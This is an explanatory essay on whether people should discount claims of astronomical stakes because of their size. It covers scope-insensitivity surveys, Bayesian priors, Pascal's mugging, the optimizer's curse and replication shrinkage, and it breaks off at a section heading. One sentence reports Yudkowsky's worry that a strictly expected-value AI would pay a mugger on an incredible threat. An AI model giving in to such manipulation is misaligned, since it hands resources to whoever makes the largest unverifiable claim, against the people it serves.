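# Discounting claims of astronomical stakes because of their size

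## What does it mean to doubt a claim because its number is so large?

Discounting for size means giving a claim less credence because the number in it is larger. This matters most for claims of astronomical stakes, which concern far more people than are now alive, usually because they include people who may live in the future. Few listeners raise their concern in proportion to such numbers. Economists and psychologists call this scope insensitivity, meaning that people value a good or a harm about the same even when the number affected changes greatly, and many of them treat it as an error. The defence examined here is that listeners may have noticed the number and have sound reasons not to believe it.

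The best-known case of scope insensitivity comes from a survey about birds. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Exxon paid economists at the Research Triangle Institute to test contingent valuation, a method of pricing natural resources by asking people what they would pay to protect them. For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues recruited shoppers at two malls in suburban Atlanta and randomly gave each shopper one of three versions of a questionnaire. Every version described migrating ducks and geese drowning in ponds of waste oil in the southwestern United States, and a proposed rule that would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting. Respondents wrote down the most their household would agree to pay each year, in higher prices, to prevent the deaths. The versions differed only in how many deaths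 the netting would prevent and what share of the region's 8.5 million migratory waterfowl that number represented.

| Deaths prevented each year | Share of the region's waterfowl, as respondents read it | Answers analysed | Mean offer | Median offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | much less than 1% | 288 | $80 | $25 |
| 20,000 | less than 1% | 286 | $78 | $25 |
| 200,000 | about 2% | 281 | $88 | $25 |

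A hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the mean offer by a tenth and left the median unchanged. Desvousges and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in most of their statistical tests.

Critics have disputed how strong the study's evidence is. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, pointed out that the percentages could make all three problems look small, and that a few very large offers distorted the averages. When Carson reanalysed a version of the data without the extreme answers, offers did rise with the share of birds saved. He still conceded that anyone willing to accept a quick shopping-mall survey should count the study as evidence of insensitivity.

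Carson also lists another explanation, that respondents may doubt anyone will deliver the good on offer rather than neglect the numbers. The amount they offer can't distinguish doubt from neglect, because it depends both on how much they care about a bird and on how far they believe the nets will save the birds. As a rough calculation, suppose that respondents valued every bird equally and thought the nets would save either the stated number or none. The mean offer was 4 cents a bird in the smallest version and less than a twentieth of a cent in the largest. For doubt alone to explain that gap, respondents would have to be about ninety times less confident that the nets would save 200,000 birds than that they would save 2,000. That is a steep fall in confidence when the researchers presented the number as fact, so doubt probably explains only part of the result. Doubt is a more plausible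 defence where nobody can check the number.

### Three ways of not scaling

Someone who discounts a claim because of its size believes that a claim becomes less credible as its number grows. They assign the claim a lower probability but don't change the value they place on each life. This is a belief about the world, and it differs from two other reasons people have for not scaling their concern with a number. One is a moral view on which each further life counts for less than the one before. The other is a rule of ignoring any outcome whose probability falls below a cut-off, which is a rule about risk.

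The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose that a charity promises to save 1,000 lives with a grant, and that a donor sees a 1 in 10 chance that the promise is true and thinks the grant will otherwise achieve nothing. The expected value of the grant is 100 lives. A rival charity promises to save 1,000,000 lives with the same money. If the donor leaves the probability at 1 in 10, the expected value is 100,000 lives and the rival should get the grant.

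A donor who values each additional life less also leaves the probability at 1 in 10, but puts a lower value on saving the million. If value grows with the square root of the number saved, a million lives are worth about 32 times as much as a thousand, instead of 1,000 times as much. A donor who ignores chances below one in a million has no objection to either charity, since 1 in 10 is far above the cut-off. The same donor would pay nothing to avert a disaster with a 1 in 10 million chance of happening, whether it threatened a village or a continent. A donor who discounts for size finds the rival's promise harder to believe. If this donor lowers the probability to 1 in 10,000, the rival's expected value is again 100 lives, equal to the other charity's.

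If an audit proves that the rival really would save a million lives, the donor who discounted the claim for its size no longer has a reason to, and should care a thousand times as much as about a proven thousand. The donor who values lives by the square root of their number still cares only about 32 times as much, because an audit doesn't change what a life is worth.

The cut-off rule also has a weakness that discounting for size avoids. The Effective Altruism Forum's reference entry *Pascal's mugging* explains that how small a probability looks depends on how one divides the risk. A 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe in a century seems well worth attention. Divided evenly, it comes to about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute, and someone who ignored every chance that small could ignore the whole century's risk one minute at a time.

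### Prior, evidence and posterior

The vocabulary for doubt of this kind comes from Bayesian reasoning, the standard account of how evidence should change belief. The prior is the probability that one gives a claim before taking a piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability one gives it afterwards. The likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. With odds in place of probabilities, updating takes a single multiplication:

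posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The same evidence can make the smaller of the two charities' promises probable and leave the larger one improbable. Suppose an independent evaluator, which endorses 90 per cent of true promises and 1 per cent of false ones, endorses both. Each endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of 90. The promise to save 1,000 lives has a prior of 1 in 10, or odds of 1 to 9. The endorsement raises the odds to 90 to 9, or 10 to 1, which is a posterior of about 91 per cent. The promise to save a million lives has a prior of 1 in 10,000, or odds of 1 to 9,999. The endorsement raises those odds to 90 to 9,999, which is a posterior of just under 1 per cent.

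The two promises had the same expected value before the evaluator reported. It is now about 900 lives for the smaller promise and about 8,900 for the larger, even though the larger is still improbable. The smaller promise's probability had little room to rise, while the larger's could grow almost ninetyfold. A donor can therefore discount heavily for size and still back the larger claim on fairly ordinary evidence.

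A claim's size can lower its prior, and it can also weaken the evidence for the claim. An honest speaker gives a huge number only when the facts support it, whereas a liar or an enthusiast can pick any number, and a bigger one may attract more money. If false claims tend to involve large numbers, then hearing someone state a large number is poor evidence that it is true. The defence of discounting relies on both effects. Few people are ever in a position to affect vast numbers of others, which is a reason for a low prior. Speakers exaggerate large claims more often, which is a reason for a low likelihood ratio. Either effect pulls the listener's estimate back towards their prior expectation, which statisticians call shrinkage.

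### Pascal's mugging

The standard test of this reasoning is a thought experiment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and artificial intelligence. *Pascal's Mugging* (2007) imagines a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows stand for repeated exponentiation. 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power of 27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of about 7.6 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below, and the fourth arrow makes the stranger's number far larger still.

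Nobody believes the stranger, but ordinary disbelief makes no practical difference to the calculation. Yudkowsky imagines a probability written as a decimal point, a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying the stranger's number, 3↑↑↑↑3, by that fraction leaves it unchanged for all practical purposes. Because 3↑↑↑↑3 takes so few symbols to write, a prior that penalises only complicated descriptions cannot shrink fast enough to offset its size. Yudkowsky's practical worry was that an AI that calculated strictly in this way would pay the stranger, even though a person would dismiss the claim.

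*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom 2009) retells the story as a dialogue with easy-to-follow numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to pay back a multiple of that amount the next day. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his word at 1 in 1,000, so the mugger offers 2,000 times the amount. Pascal refuses because, although he might see a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting back 100 livres, he thinks the chance of getting 20,000 is far lower. At this point in the dialogue, discounting the promise for its size protects him.

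The mugger then says that he has magic powers, and asks how probable it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he might make that night, however generous. Pascal answers one in ten quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>). The mugger names his offer only after hearing this answer. The wallet is worth one happy day of life to Pascal, and in return the mugger will give him an extra 1,000 quadrillion (10<sup>18</sup>) happy days. Multiplying 10<sup>18</sup> days by a chance of one in 10<sup>16</sup> gives an expected 100 days in exchange for one. Pascal admits that he can see no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

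On the view that favours discounting, Pascal's mistake was to settle on a probability before he heard the sum the mugger was offering. *Pascal's mugging and the order of quantification*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, puts this in logical terms. The mugger relies on there being, for any fixed probability, a sum large enough to outweigh it. He loses that advantage if the probability depends on the sum and their product always stays below some small amount.

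Whether Pascal should hand over his wallet then depends on how fast the function falls. If his credence drops to a tenth each time the promise grows tenfold, the expected return stays the same, so a larger promise gives him no more reason to agree than a small one did. If his credence only halves each time, the expected return grows fivefold with every added zero, and the mugger will eventually succeed if he keeps adding them. Pascal therefore needs a reason for his credence to fall steeply, as well as general suspicion. One possible reason, which LessWrong's entry *Pascal's mugging* attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, is that hardly anyone can be in a unique position to affect so many others. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post argued instead that someone who really had such power would gain by overstating it, so a number too large for anyone to check looks like a bluff.

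### Claims made in earnest

The mugger is easy to dismiss because he behaves like a liar, but people also put forward enormous numbers sincerely, with calculations to support them. In a later dialogue, *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger argues from published estimates that Pascal can look up. The Earth should remain habitable for around a billion years. If an average of a billion people are alive throughout that time, there would be 10<sup>18</sup> years of life, so around ten quadrillion (10<sup>16</sup>) people could still come to exist if each lived for a century.

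Bostrom's 2013 paper *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* gave a far larger figure. It argued that a technologically mature civilisation, spread across the part of the universe it could reach, might support at least 10<sup>52</sup> human lives of ordinary length. These would be the lives of brain emulations, which are human minds running as software. Bostrom estimated how much computing such a civilisation could do, converted it into 10<sup>54</sup> years of experience, and divided by about a hundred years per life. The result describes what could happen if several assumptions about physics, engineering and the nature of minds all hold, and is not a forecast.

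At that scale, even a tiny probability leaves the expected value enormous. An act with one chance in 10<sup>30</sup> of securing such a future would be worth 10<sup>22</sup> lives in expectation, over a trillion times the present population of the world. Someone who finds that conclusion incredible can doubt any of the three claims it depends on: that so many lives are possible, that our descendants would choose to create them, and that the act changes the odds. Physicists and engineers can examine the first claim, and it may well hold up. The third is more vulnerable to a discount for size, because it puts one donor or researcher, out of everyone who might ever live, in a position to decide the fate of all the rest with a small effort.

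## Do people hold back because they disbelieve the number?

Researchers can't tell from the sum people offer whether doubt about the number or neglect of its size kept it low, so a few have measured the doubt directly, mostly in surveys about environmental damage. These surveys let them compare what people believe with what they will pay, though the quantities involved, such as thousands of birds or hundreds of kilometres of coast, are tiny beside those in arguments about astronomical stakes.

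### How strong the disbelief must be

Suppose that a respondent values every bird equally, at v dollars, and thinks that a scheme will save the stated number N with probability p and otherwise save none. The most the respondent should offer is then:

offer = v × N × p

If doubt alone explains the equal median offers in the bird survey, then N × p, the number of birds promised times the chance people give the nets of working, must be the same for 2,000 birds as for 200,000. People would therefore have to think the nets were 100 times less likely to save the larger number. Someone certain that the nets would save 2,000 birds would have to give them a 1 in 100 chance of saving 200,000, and someone who gave them an even chance of saving 2,000 would have to give them a 1 in 200 chance of saving 200,000.

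Doubt can flatten the offers only if it grows with the number of birds. If respondents think that any government scheme has only a 1 in 10 chance of working, they should cut both offers to a tenth, and still offer a hundred times as much for 200,000 birds as for 2,000.

Respondents may also believe that the nets will save some birds, but fewer than the questionnaire promises. This would explain the similar offers only if people who read "200,000" expected no more survivors than people who read "2,000". Respondents may also revise a small number upwards. Carson imagines a survey that tells one group that buying a habitat will protect five endangered species, and tells another that it will protect only two of them. The second group may reason that the habitat will shelter all five anyway, and offer the same amount.

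Disbelief can more easily explain why people hold back if each additional bird is worth less than the one before. If value grows with the square root of the number, 200,000 birds are worth only ten times as much as 2,000, so a tenfold fall in belief is enough to offset the difference. Since doubt and diminishing value can both contribute, a researcher who wants to know how much is due to doubt has to measure people's beliefs.

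### Measured disbelief

The most useful measurements come from Norway, where Lopes and Kipperberg (2020), in *Diagnosing Insensitivity to Scope in Contingent Valuation*, analysed a web survey of 1,400 people about the Arctic archipelago of Lofoten. Respondents read that a ship accident would certainly cause an oil spill there within ten years unless the government did more to prevent it. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of four spills and described how many birds and seals it would kill and how much shoreline it would soil, from 5 kilometres for the smallest to 400 for the largest. Respondents then voted for or against a yearly tax increase of 100 to 2,500 kroner to prevent the spill. Lopes and Kipperberg used the votes at each amount to estimate what the average household would pay.

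Later in the questionnaire, respondents estimated how likely each of the four levels of damage was in the next ten years. Although they had read that the spill was certain, they gave the smallest level an average probability of 54 per cent and the largest 27 per cent. The last column of the table gives Lopes and Kipperberg's estimate of what people would have paid if they had thought all four spills equally likely.

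| Spill | Average perceived probability | Yearly payment (kroner) | Yearly payment with belief equalised (kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small (5 km of coast) | 54% | 1,086 | 1,020 |
| Medium | 43% | 1,418 | 1,225 |
| Large | 33% | 1,639 | 2,015 |
| Very large (400 km of coast) | 27% | 1,869 | 2,394 |

People would pay 1.7 times as much to prevent the largest spill as to prevent the smallest before the correction, and 2.3 times as much after it. Doubt had masked some of their concern about size, but the largest spill soiled 80 times as much coast. If respondents valued every kilometre equally, belief would have had to fall about 46-fold to produce the payments in the third column, but it fell only twofold. A 46-fold fall is about five and a half halvings, and disbelief accounts for one of them.

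In the Lofoten case, people's belief in the stated damage fell by roughly 30 per cent for each tenfold increase in the amount of soiled coast. To justify refusing the mugger, Pascal's belief would have to fall by 90 per cent for each tenfold increase in the promised reward.

The survey may overstate the relevant doubt, because respondents voted on one spill but judged the likelihood of all four, and the comparison may have led them to rate the bigger ones as less likely. It may also understate the doubt, because Lopes and Kipperberg dropped about a quarter of respondents for the reasons they gave for their votes, and some of those people had said that they expected no spill at all. The payments are also uncertain. A second method, which doesn't assume that people's valuations follow a bell curve, put the payment for the largest spill only 16 per cent above the payment for the smallest. If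 that estimate is right, disbelief would have to account for an even weaker response to the size of the spill.

The survey also supports the point about general distrust. When Lopes and Kipperberg adjusted for whether people thought their answers would have any consequences, the estimated payments rose for every size of spill, but the payment for the largest was still about 1.7 times that for the smallest. They think payments increase so little with spill size mainly because the value of preventing further damage diminishes sharply. Norwegians regard Lofoten as exceptional, and once oil has spoiled it, they may not care much how far the oil has spread.

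Doubt had a clearer effect in a survey about a wetland. Powe and Bateman (2004), in *Investigating Insensitivity to Scope*, asked people to vote on paying for a scheme that would protect either the whole area or part of it. At first the answers were only mixed evidence that people would pay more for the whole. Once Powe and Bateman allowed for how realistic respondents thought each scheme was, the difference became highly significant. This shows that people would pay more for the whole area when doubt is accounted for, but not that the amount rose in proportion to the area protected.

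Doubt can even make people value a larger good less than a smaller one. Carson describes a study by Richard Ready in which people valued preserving all of Kentucky's horse farms less than preserving 75 per cent of them. Ready thought that respondents found complete preservation implausible, and Carson agrees, citing experiments by Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues in which people thought very large programmes less likely to be carried out. The explanation works well in Kentucky because the two programmes are close in size. Preserving every farm saves only a third more than preserving 75 per cent, so the order reverses if people think full preservation is just over a quarter less likely to happen. If one programme were a hundred times larger than the other, the same doubt would leave most of the difference intact.

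### Doubting what one is told

People doubt researchers even when the researchers tell the truth and insist on it. *Explaining Purportedly Irrational Behavior by Modeling Skepticism in Task Parameters* (McKenzie, Wixted and Noelle, 2004) reports an experiment with 107 students in San Diego. The experimenters flashed a letter and a number on a screen for a few hundredths of a second, and after each flash the students stated how confident they were that the letter was a B and that the number was a 6. In a later round, the experimenters truthfully told the students that exactly one of these two targets would appear every time, and had them say aloud that they understood.

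A student who fully trusts that instruction should revise both answers. Suppose the student would otherwise be 80 per cent confident of the B and 40 per cent confident of the 6. The chance of a B without a 6 is 0.8 × 0.6, or 0.48, and the chance of a 6 without a B is 0.2 × 0.4, or 0.08. If these are the only two possibilities, confidence in the B should rise to 0.48 ÷ 0.56, or 86 per cent, and confidence in the 6 should fall to 14 per cent. On the whole, the students revised their answers less than this.

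Psychologists would usually call the shortfall an error. McKenzie and colleagues tried a model in which students can doubt the instruction, where r is how reliable they think the experimenter is. At r = 1 they trust the experimenter completely, and at r = 0.5 the instruction tells them nothing. In the example, the student's confidence in the 6 should fall to 14 per cent if r is 1, but only to 24 per cent if r is 0.8.

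The model fitted the answers better than one that assumed full trust. When the experimenters asked afterwards, 38 of the 98 students whose answers they analysed admitted they had not fully believed the instruction. These doubters had an average r of about 0.8, and the self-described believers about 0.93. The likelihood ratio a student gives to the experimenter's word is r ÷ (1 − r), so these averages correspond to ratios of about 4 and 13.

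Students who knew that their answers were off might have claimed doubt as an excuse, so McKenzie and colleagues ran a second experiment, with 103 students, in which they assigned the instructions at random. They told half the students that exactly one target would appear every time and the other half that this would happen 80 per cent of the time. Both statements were true. The average r was 0.81 in the first group and 0.68 in the second. The experiment varied how much reason the students had to expect a single target, but it did not vary their trust in the experimenter, a limitation that the researchers acknowledge.

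Neither experiment involved a large number, so they can't show that doubt grows with size. But they make it unsafe to assume that shoppers accepted a figure just because a questionnaire stated it. They also suggest that ordinary distrust is mild. A student with an r of 0.8 still treats the experimenter's word as fair evidence, which is much less doubt than it takes to cut a probability to a hundredth.

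A surprising claim can also make people trust the speaker less. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins and colleagues (2018) asked participants to rate the reliability of fictional speakers from 0 to 10, before and after reading a claim from each one. One speaker, for example, recommended valium as one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Among volunteers recruited largely through Lund University in Sweden, an unexpected claim lowered the rating by 1.1 points on average, and an expected one raised it by about half a point. In a repeat with 79 online workers, ratings fell by only 0.2 points after unexpected claims, a change too small to distinguish from no effect.

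In a further experiment, with 416 online workers, Collins and colleagues did not mention reliability. Participants read two claims by the same speaker on different subjects and rated only the second. They found it 0.6 points out of 10 less convincing when the first claim was unexpected than when it was expected. An implausible opening seems to make listeners warier of what follows. If so, someone who leads with an astronomical figure may weaken listeners' trust in the rest of the case, including parts they would otherwise have accepted easily. This is an extrapolation, because the claims in the experiment were odd but not especially large, and a point on a reliability scale doesn't translate into a probability.

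Psychologists call the habit behind these results plausibility checking. *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* defines it as comparing what we hear with what we already believe, and rejecting it more readily the more the two conflict. *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information* argues that this is sensible because other people have their own interests and may mislead us. A good argument or trust in the speaker can overcome the resistance.

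A listener can check a number in this way only if they already have some idea of what it should be. Most people know roughly what a house costs and would balk at a price a hundred times too high. Few shoppers in Atlanta could have had any idea how many ducks die in waste oil ponds, so 200,000 deaths would have seemed no less plausible to them than 2,000. The same ignorance makes it hard to feel how much worse the larger number is. People who have nothing to compare a number with are therefore more likely to neglect its size and less likely to doubt it.

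### Flat responses to numbers that few would doubt

Some of the evidence for scope insensitivity involves quantities that no speaker could easily inflate. In a study by Peter Diamond and colleagues that Carson reanalysed, one group said how much they would pay to protect the Selway-Bitterroot wilderness in the Rocky Mountains, and another said how much they would pay to protect all 57 wilderness areas in the region. Selway-Bitterroot makes up about a tenth of the total acreage. The average offers were $29 for Selway-Bitterroot and $79 for all 57 areas. People offered more for the larger total, which Carson counts as proof that they respond to size, but they offered less than three times as much for about ten times the land. A respondent might doubt that the government could protect every area, but would hardly doubt that the areas exist.

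Daniel Kahneman, the psychologist who first raised the problem, reported a similar response from Toronto residents, who would pay only slightly more to preserve fish in all of Ontario's lakes than in Muskoka, a small part of the province. Carson estimated from Kahneman's graph that the difference was about 50 per cent, and objected that Kahneman had never published a statistical test. Even a rise of 50 per cent is small for a whole province, and Ontario residents presumably know that the province is much bigger than Muskoka.

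People sometimes respond to size only when the question is clear. Carson mentions a pilot survey by Douglas Krieger in which people valued a full programme of information about toxins in sport fish no more than a partial one. After Krieger rewrote the survey more clearly, respondents did distinguish between the two. Other researchers gave the bird questionnaire to 87 people, who talked through their answers with an interviewer in person. The median offer was $25 for the smallest number of birds and $50 for the largest. The groups were small and the researchers found no significant difference between them, but Carson found one after taking the order of the sizes into account. If closer attention does raise offers for larger numbers, inattention must have been keeping those offers low.

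Side-by-side comparisons point the same way. When the same person values several sizes of a good, Carson reports, researchers almost always find that the person offers more for the larger ones. Disbelief doesn't obviously explain this, because someone who thinks a scheme to save 200,000 birds will probably fail should still think so after reading about a scheme to save 2,000. But if they had no sense of whether 200,000 was a lot, the smaller number gives them something to compare it with.

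Critics of these surveys have answered that respondents who see several sizes name a bigger sum for a bigger number just to look consistent, without thinking about either. Carson's counterexample is a study of three successive rises in the water level of Mono Lake in California, in which respondents evidently read the details. They valued the second rise more highly than the first, but the third much less than either, because it would topple many of the lake's famous mineral towers.

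The gap between single and joint judgements does not always appear, though. A separate team asked Norwegians to each value all four Lofoten spills, and the payments were almost identical to those Lopes and Kipperberg found when each respondent voted on only one. The match is imperfect because the separate team asked about a one-time payment instead of a yearly one, but it suggests that Lopes and Kipperberg's respondents were not simply missing a comparison. Diminishing value fits that result better than neglect does.

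### Paying for a promise one doubts

The defence of discounting assumes that people who disbelieve a large promise will refuse to pay much for it. In *Betting on Scams* (2025), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that some people pay a lot for promises they think are very likely false. His main example is Eve, a woman from Becky Holmes's book on romance fraud. A man she had met on a dating app said he was a soldier in South Sudan, sent her a picture of a box of gold bars, and asked for £5,000 to ship them to England. Eve refused but kept sending him smaller amounts, including £1,200 towards his travel.

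Levy doubts that a competent adult could fully believe such a story for weeks, with time every day to think it over. Levy thinks the victim is placing a bet, much as people buy lottery tickets without expecting to win. But lottery players seldom stake thousands of pounds at such odds. Levy explains the larger stakes by arguing that a lottery player bets only on the future, while Eve was also betting that her life had already changed and that someone loved her. Sending money let her keep enjoying that possibility.

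If Levy is right, real people sometimes do what Pascal did in Bostrom's dialogue and hand over money on a promise they consider almost certainly false. In that case, payment is a poor guide to belief, and disbelief protects people from enormous promises less than the defence implies. But Levy infers victims' beliefs from the implausibility of the stories and the doubts victims report, without measuring those beliefs during the fraud. Levy also accepts that some frauds succeed by finding the few people credulous enough to believe them. And victims enjoy the fantasy themselves, while a taxpayer asked about distant ducks or future generations gets little of that pleasure. These frauds are therefore weaker evidence against discounting than large gifts to charities the donors distrusted would be.

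Levy suggests an experiment to test the idea. A partner with a known chance of lying would tell players that they had already won some money, which was hidden for the moment. If Levy is right, the players should bet more on the partner's claim than on a card draw with the same odds.

### Telling disbelief from neglect

Of the studies described here, only the Lofoten survey gives a figure for how fast belief falls as the number grows, and it found a twofold fall. A fall of that size would explain the equal median offers in the bird survey only if respondents valued 200,000 birds just twice as highly as 2,000. If they valued them a hundred times as highly, belief would have to fall a hundredfold. The bird survey didn't measure belief, so it could have fallen further among the shoppers than among the Norwegians, but nothing suggests that it fell a hundredfold.

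A better study would change how believable the promise is without changing the number. Researchers could randomly assign people either 2,000 or 10,000 birds, a gap small enough that nobody would need to offer more than they can afford. Half of each group would read an ordinary promise. The other half would give their money to a third party, who would release it if independent inspectors confirmed that the nets had saved the full number and return it otherwise.

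Under that guarantee, respondents who doubt the birds will be saved have no reason to offer less, since they lose the money only if the birds survive. Suppose people offer $25 under the ordinary promise, whether it covers 2,000 birds or 10,000. If disbelief is the whole explanation and people value each bird equally, offers under the guarantee should be five times as high for 10,000 birds as for 2,000. If people are neglecting the number, the guarantee might raise both offers, but by about the same amount.

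Even under the guarantee, people might make equal offers because they care little about the extra birds. To check, the researchers could show another group both numbers side by side under the same guarantee. This group would offer a good deal more for 10,000 birds than for 2,000 if the equal offers came from neglecting the number, but not if people care little about the extra 8,000.

The researchers would also need to ask how many birds each person expected the nets to save, and to confirm that people believed the guarantee, since many of the San Diego students doubted a plain instruction. The answers would need checking too. Levy recounts a US government survey during the Covid pandemic in which 4 per cent of Americans said they had gargled with or drunk household cleaners. When other researchers repeated the question with tests for careless and insincere answers, almost everyone who said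 yes failed those tests. Paying people to predict accurately how many birds survive would give them a reason to report what they really expect.

A refund works only if someone can eventually count the survivors. Nobody alive today will be able to check whether a promise about people who might exist in a million years was kept, so researchers studying such claims would have to rely on what people say they believe.

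## Do very large claims usually turn out to be exaggerated?

Very large claims tend to shrink when someone checks them, and this can happen even if nobody lied or made a careless mistake. Anyone who compares many rough estimates and acts on the largest has usually picked one that is too high by chance.

### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

Suppose three charities would each save 100 lives with a grant. An evaluator's estimate for each is equally likely to be 50 lives too high or 50 too low, so it is right on average. A donor funds the charity with the highest estimate. That estimate will be 150 unless all three are low, which happens one time in eight. The donor therefore expects to save an average of (7/8 × 150) + (1/8 × 50), or 137.5 lives, but the grant saves only 100. With ten charities to choose from, the highest estimate would almost always be 150.

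Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even when none of the estimates is biased. If three options are equally good and the errors follow a bell curve, the average disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical size of an error. It rises to about 1.5 with ten options and about 2 with thirty.

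The disappointment is smaller when some options are better than others, because the best one is then often chosen on its merits. Smith and Winkler initially overstated this reduction because of a mistake in their simulation, and published new figures in a 2007 correction. The table gives some of their results for three options whose true values are evenly spaced.

| Gap between true values (standard deviations of error) | Average disappointment, as first printed | Average disappointment, corrected | Chance of picking the best option |
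|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

With a gap of one standard deviation, people pick the best option about three times in four and still expect too much of it. If all the estimates are equally rough, the curse is a reason to expect less from the chosen option, but not to choose differently. It can change the choice when some estimates are much rougher than others, because a rough estimate is more likely to rank highest by luck.

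How much this matters depends on how far off the estimates usually are. If evaluators are typically wrong by a factor of ten, the best-looking of thirty equally good options will usually look about a hundred times better than it is. A former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, writing on the website Coverage Critic, worries that people who compare causes are often at least this uncertain. Smith and Winkler recommend correcting the estimates with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The analyst objects that a good correction needs a record of how past estimates turned out, which most philanthropy lacks.

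### Selection by journals and by claimants

Readers of scientific journals see only selected results, which can exaggerate the true effects. Suppose a reminder letter raises clinic attendance by 2 percentage points, and researchers test it in a small trial with a standard error of 4 points. A measured rise will be statistically significant only if it is at least about 8 points. If journals print only significant improvements, every small trial of the letter that they print will overstate its effect about fourfold or more. A trial 64 times as large would have a standard error of half a point and would usually detect the true effect, so the published results would be much closer to the truth.

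Statisticians have known about this problem since at least 1976, when the paper *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation* pointed out that the first few published studies of a new treatment almost always overestimate its benefit, even if the treatment really is better.

People making claims can also choose which results to report. A charity might calculate its impact in ten defensible ways and advertise only the highest figure. If the methods' errors are independent, that figure will be about one and a half standard deviations too high on average, just as if a donor had picked the best-looking of ten equally effective charities. A donor who sees only that figure can't tell how many others the charity set aside.

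Drug trials give some idea of the combined effect of incentives and selection. *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials* matched trials that had supported a drug's approval in the United States with later trials of the same drug for the same condition. In 12 comparisons, the estimated benefits were on average 50 per cent higher in the earlier trials, with a margin of error from 1 to 123 per cent. Drug companies want good results before approval, but some of the gap would appear even if every company were scrupulous, because regulators approve drugs whose trials went well.

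### How far published effects shrink

Exaggeration is easier to check for in medicine because different teams often test the same treatment. In *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012) examined about 85,000 comparisons in Cochrane reviews, which pool the evidence on medical questions. They looked for statistically significant odds ratios of at least 5. An odds ratio of 5 means that the odds of an outcome, such as recovery, are five times as high with one treatment as with another.

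About a tenth of the topics had a very large effect in the first published trial. Pereira and colleagues randomly sampled 250 of these topics and compared the first trial with the pooled result of all the trials. The effect shrank in 90 per cent of cases, and the median odds ratio fell from 11.88 to 4.20. In another 250 topics, where the very large effect first appeared in a later trial, it shrank in 98 per cent of cases, and the median fell from 10.02 to 2.60. The pooled results included the trial with the very large effect, so pooling only the other trials would have shown an even steeper fall.

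Most of the striking trials were small. Half of those that were the first on their topic recorded 18 or fewer events, such as deaths or recoveries. Only 46 of the 500 effects stayed very large with strong statistical support, and none of those concerned mortality. Still, a median odds ratio of 4.20 is a substantial effect. *How Often Does an Individual Trial Agree with Its Corresponding Meta-Analysis?*, which covers 647 pooled analyses, found that when the first trial of a treatment is significant, it almost always gets the direction of the effect right. Someone who reads about a miracle cure can therefore generally expect the treatment to help, but only modestly.

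Researchers in other fields have checked published results by repeating the studies. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) repeated tests of 274 claims from 164 papers. They measured effects as correlations, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The median effect fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. The effect shrank in 80 per cent of the papers where they could compare the two.

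Effects reported in laboratory science have also been much smaller when experiments were repeated. Errington, Mathur and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology*, repeated 50 experiments from prominent papers and found that the median positive effect was 85 per cent smaller than in the originals. For *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, 56 laboratories repeated experiments that used three common methods. The typical ratio between the groups being compared was 58 per cent lower in the repeated experiments.

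These projects show that published effects shrink when replicated, but not that larger claims deserve less belief than smaller ones. If every effect shrank by the same proportion, the largest would remain the largest. Tyner and colleagues found that bigger original effects tended to produce bigger replications, with a rank correlation of 0.43. A large published effect is therefore some evidence of a large real one. They also note that because they replicated only positive results, some decline was likely even if the original research was sound.

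Other comparisons show much less exaggeration. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that very large medical trials and smaller ones agreed on average, although smaller trials that came first tended to be more favourable. *The Impact of Study Size on COVID‐19 Treatment Outcomes* found that small trials gave odds ratios about 15 per cent more favourable than large ones. Brodeur and colleagues (2026) found that reanalysis left 69 per cent of effects between half and double their original size. Another 16 per cent at least doubled, while 9 per cent fell to half or less and 6 per cent changed direction. New data seem to shrink published effects more reliably than reanalysis does, as one would expect if luck and selection cause much of the exaggeration.

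Research on nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as a reworded letter, provides the clearest measurement of selection. In *RCTs to Scale*, DellaVigna and Linos (2022) compared trials published in academic journals with all 126 trials run by two of the largest government nudge teams in the United States, which covered 23 million people. Nudges raised take-up by an average of 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials and 1.4 points in the government trials, about a sixth as much. They attribute about 70 per cent of the difference to selective publication, which small trials made worse, and most of the rest to differences between the nudges.

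Before publishing those results, they asked people to predict them. An earlier version of the paper (2020) reports that most forecasters overestimated the effects, but that people who ran nudges for a living were almost perfectly calibrated. Practitioners may have done better because they see the failures as well as the successes. If so, people who know a field's full record can discount its claims by about the right amount, which is harder for someone who has only read the published successes.

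### The price of deworming

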